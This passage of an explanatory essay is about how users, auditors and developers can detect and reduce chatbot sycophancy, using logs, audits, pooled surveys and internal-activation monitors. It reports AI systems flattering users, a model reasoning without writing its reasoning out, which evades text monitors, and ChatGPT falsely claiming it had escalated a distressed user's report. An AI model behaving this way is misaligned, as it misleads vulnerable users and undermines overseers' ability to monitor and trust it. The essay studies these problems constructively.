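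A log would store each question with the user's prediction, the chatbot's prediction and the date she expects to know the answer. Suppose the café owner has been running a market stall and has ten such entries. In one, she expected to sell 90 cups of coffee a day, the chatbot predicted 80, and she sold 45. In nine of the ten, the chatbot's estimate missed in the direction of her guess. If an honest advisor's misses were equally likely to be toward her guess or away from it, nine or more of the ten would be toward it only about 1% of the time.

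That doesn't prove flattery, because she and the chatbot may have started from the same overly optimistic assumptions about coffee stalls. Either way, ten entries are enough to give her good reason to expect, before she signs a lease, that its 75% estimate for the café is too high. A log wouldn't help someone who wants to know whether she was unfair to her sister.

### Learning from other people's conversations

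An audit can give the café owner evidence that she couldn't get by working on her own plan. Suppose an auditor sends the chatbot several hundred business plans from confident-sounding owners, half of them sound and half seriously flawed. The chatbot calls 96% of the sound plans excellent, and 90% of the flawed ones. If half of all plans are sound, a plan it calls excellent has a 52% chance of being sound. She can now ignore the word "excellent", although she still doesn't know whether her own plan is sound.

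Researchers already publish audits on this scale. Conlon and Schwardmann covered 102 models, and *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) covers 106 in a study of how tag questions, such as the "right?" in its title, affect sycophancy. These audits measure each model's average tilt but are less helpful for judging its answers to a particular kind of question. Auditors have to keep some prompts secret, or developers may train on them. They should also test the app that people use, not just the programming interface.

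Transluce, an AI research organization, wants people to be able to get answers from audits on demand. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training one AI model on the results of a great many experiments on another, so that people can ask it about the other model's behavior. One sample question is whether the other model treats a user differently once it infers something about their identity. The café owner might ask whether her advisor rates a plan more highly when it thinks she wrote it. The oversight model would have to turn her question into a testable criterion and produce examples that meet it, so she wouldn't be relying only on a second chatbot's opinion of the first. As of July 2026 this was a research plan, and Steinhardt expected its details to change.

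Users could also pool their conversations. If 280 people each ran one opinion swap and shared the result, together they would have as much evidence as one person who ran 280. The obstacle is privacy, because flattery matters most in conversations about illness, money and marriage.

Survey researchers have an old method for asking questions that people don't want to answer openly. Suppose 1,000 users agree to say whether a chatbot has ever encouraged them to stop taking a medication. Each tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and those who get tails say yes regardless. If 560 say yes, about 500 of them did so because of the coin. The other 60 came from the roughly 500 who answered truthfully, which gives an estimate of 12%, give or take about three points. Nobody can tell from a single yes whether that person received such advice. But the method only works for short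 questions settled in advance, so somebody would still have to read the replies to find, for example, a missing comparison in one about fasting.

### Watching the model from the inside

All of these tools examine what the model writes. The model's maker can also examine the activity inside it, the long lists of numbers it computes while producing an answer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns this activity into text. In principle, such a tool could reveal that a model had internally represented how badly the café owner wanted a yes, even if there was no sign of this in the reply.

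Interest in this approach is growing because a model's written output is becoming less revealing. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic is shifting toward monitors that read internal activity directly. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs such monitors in production, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary defense. The team says it is targeting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words, which is a broader problem than flattery.

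A moderately good monitor would be of limited use to an individual user. Suppose that 9% of conversations about personal guidance are sycophantic, the rate Anthropic's classifier found, and that a monitor catches 80% of these while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. Only 44% of its alarms would be correct. A company could use those alarms to choose conversations for closer study, but the café owner could conclude little from a single alarm.

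A monitor may also have trouble telling whether a model is flattering a user or learning from her, if the model uses much of the same machinery for both. Shapira and colleagues found a tiny set of weights, the adjustable numbers in a trained model, that support sycophancy in openly available models. Removing them greatly reduced sycophancy and left most other abilities intact, but it also made the models worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources.

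Simpler monitors read only the text, and they can catch obvious cases. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, analyzed more than a million words of Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), he reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages. A warning based on those flags might have reached Brooks weeks before Gemini did.

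The warning would have needed to reach Brooks through a channel other than the chatbot. When he finally tried to report the conversation, ChatGPT told him it would "escalate this conversation internally" and that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag. Adler calls these false promises. A monitor that reports through the chatbot brings the user no outside evidence, since she can't tell a real alarm or all-clear from one the chatbot made up.

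### Whose job is it?

Many researchers think chatbot makers should remove the flattery so that users don't have to detect it. The simulations by Chandra and colleagues support this view, since even an ideal reasoner who knew that her chatbot might be sycophantic sometimes became certain of something false. Stanford University (2026) reports that the researchers who ran the experiments on quarrels consider sycophancy an urgent safety issue for developers and policymakers. A change by the maker also reaches users who suspect nothing, which seems to be most of them.

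Chatbot makers have some ways to reduce flattery. *Pressure, What Pressure?* split the reward used in training into five parts, including one each for resisting pressure, staying consistent and being factually correct. This reduced sycophancy by up to 17 points on a test in which the user's message suggests an answer. A company could also add the rewriting instruction that Dubois and colleagues tested to its chatbot's standing instructions, at almost no cost.

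But a maker can go too far in suppressing flattery. The models that Shapira and colleagues altered became less responsive to good evidence as well as to flattery, and *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) describes the same risk. An opinion swap would not reveal this problem, because a model that ignored everything its users said would score perfectly.

The other side doubts that makers will try hard enough. Cheng and colleagues argue that people's preference for flattering replies gives companies an incentive to allow flattery, and OpenAI's experience in April 2025 fits this argument. If makers gain from flattery, users and independent auditors need their own ways to detect it.

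Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that the incentive to flatter may be weaker than it looks. Their participants didn't prefer the more sycophantic chatbot, and they weren't more inclined to seek AI advice on the tasks where it pushed people further apart. Those tasks were mostly decisions about matters such as money and strategy. But when people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment discussed their personal lives, more than half preferred the flattering chatbot. A company that sells one chatbot for both purposes has mixed incentives, and the pressure to flatter is probably greatest on the personal questions that are hardest to check.

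In the simulations, the ideal reasoner was still far safer than the naive user because she knew how the chatbot chose what to tell her. Real users don't know this, and auditors are best placed to find out. So the simulations support publishing audits as strongly as they support action by makers.

Only a model's maker can change how it behaves for everyone, and for the leading commercial models, only the maker can run internal monitors. But if a company announces that it has removed the flattery, a user who can't check has to trust the company just as she had to trust its chatbot. Someone who doesn't profit from her approval has to measure whether the model still flatters. That could be a university or a public body, as in the trial by Dubois and colleagues, if it has access to the product people actually use.

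Even good tools would go unused much of the time. Three reruns and two extra chatbots cost several times as much as one answer, and a panel sends the café owner's finances to more companies and to a possible competitor. These drawbacks are minor when she is considering a three-year lease but far too great for a question about a birthday poem, so it would make sense for a tool to run only when she asks for a serious judgment.

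Some people won't want to ask. Dubois and colleagues caution that reducing sycophancy too aggressively could make a chatbot seem less caring, and they recommend exceptions for users who explicitly want reassurance. Someone who has just quarreled with her sister may want reassurance and not be ready to find out whether she was right.
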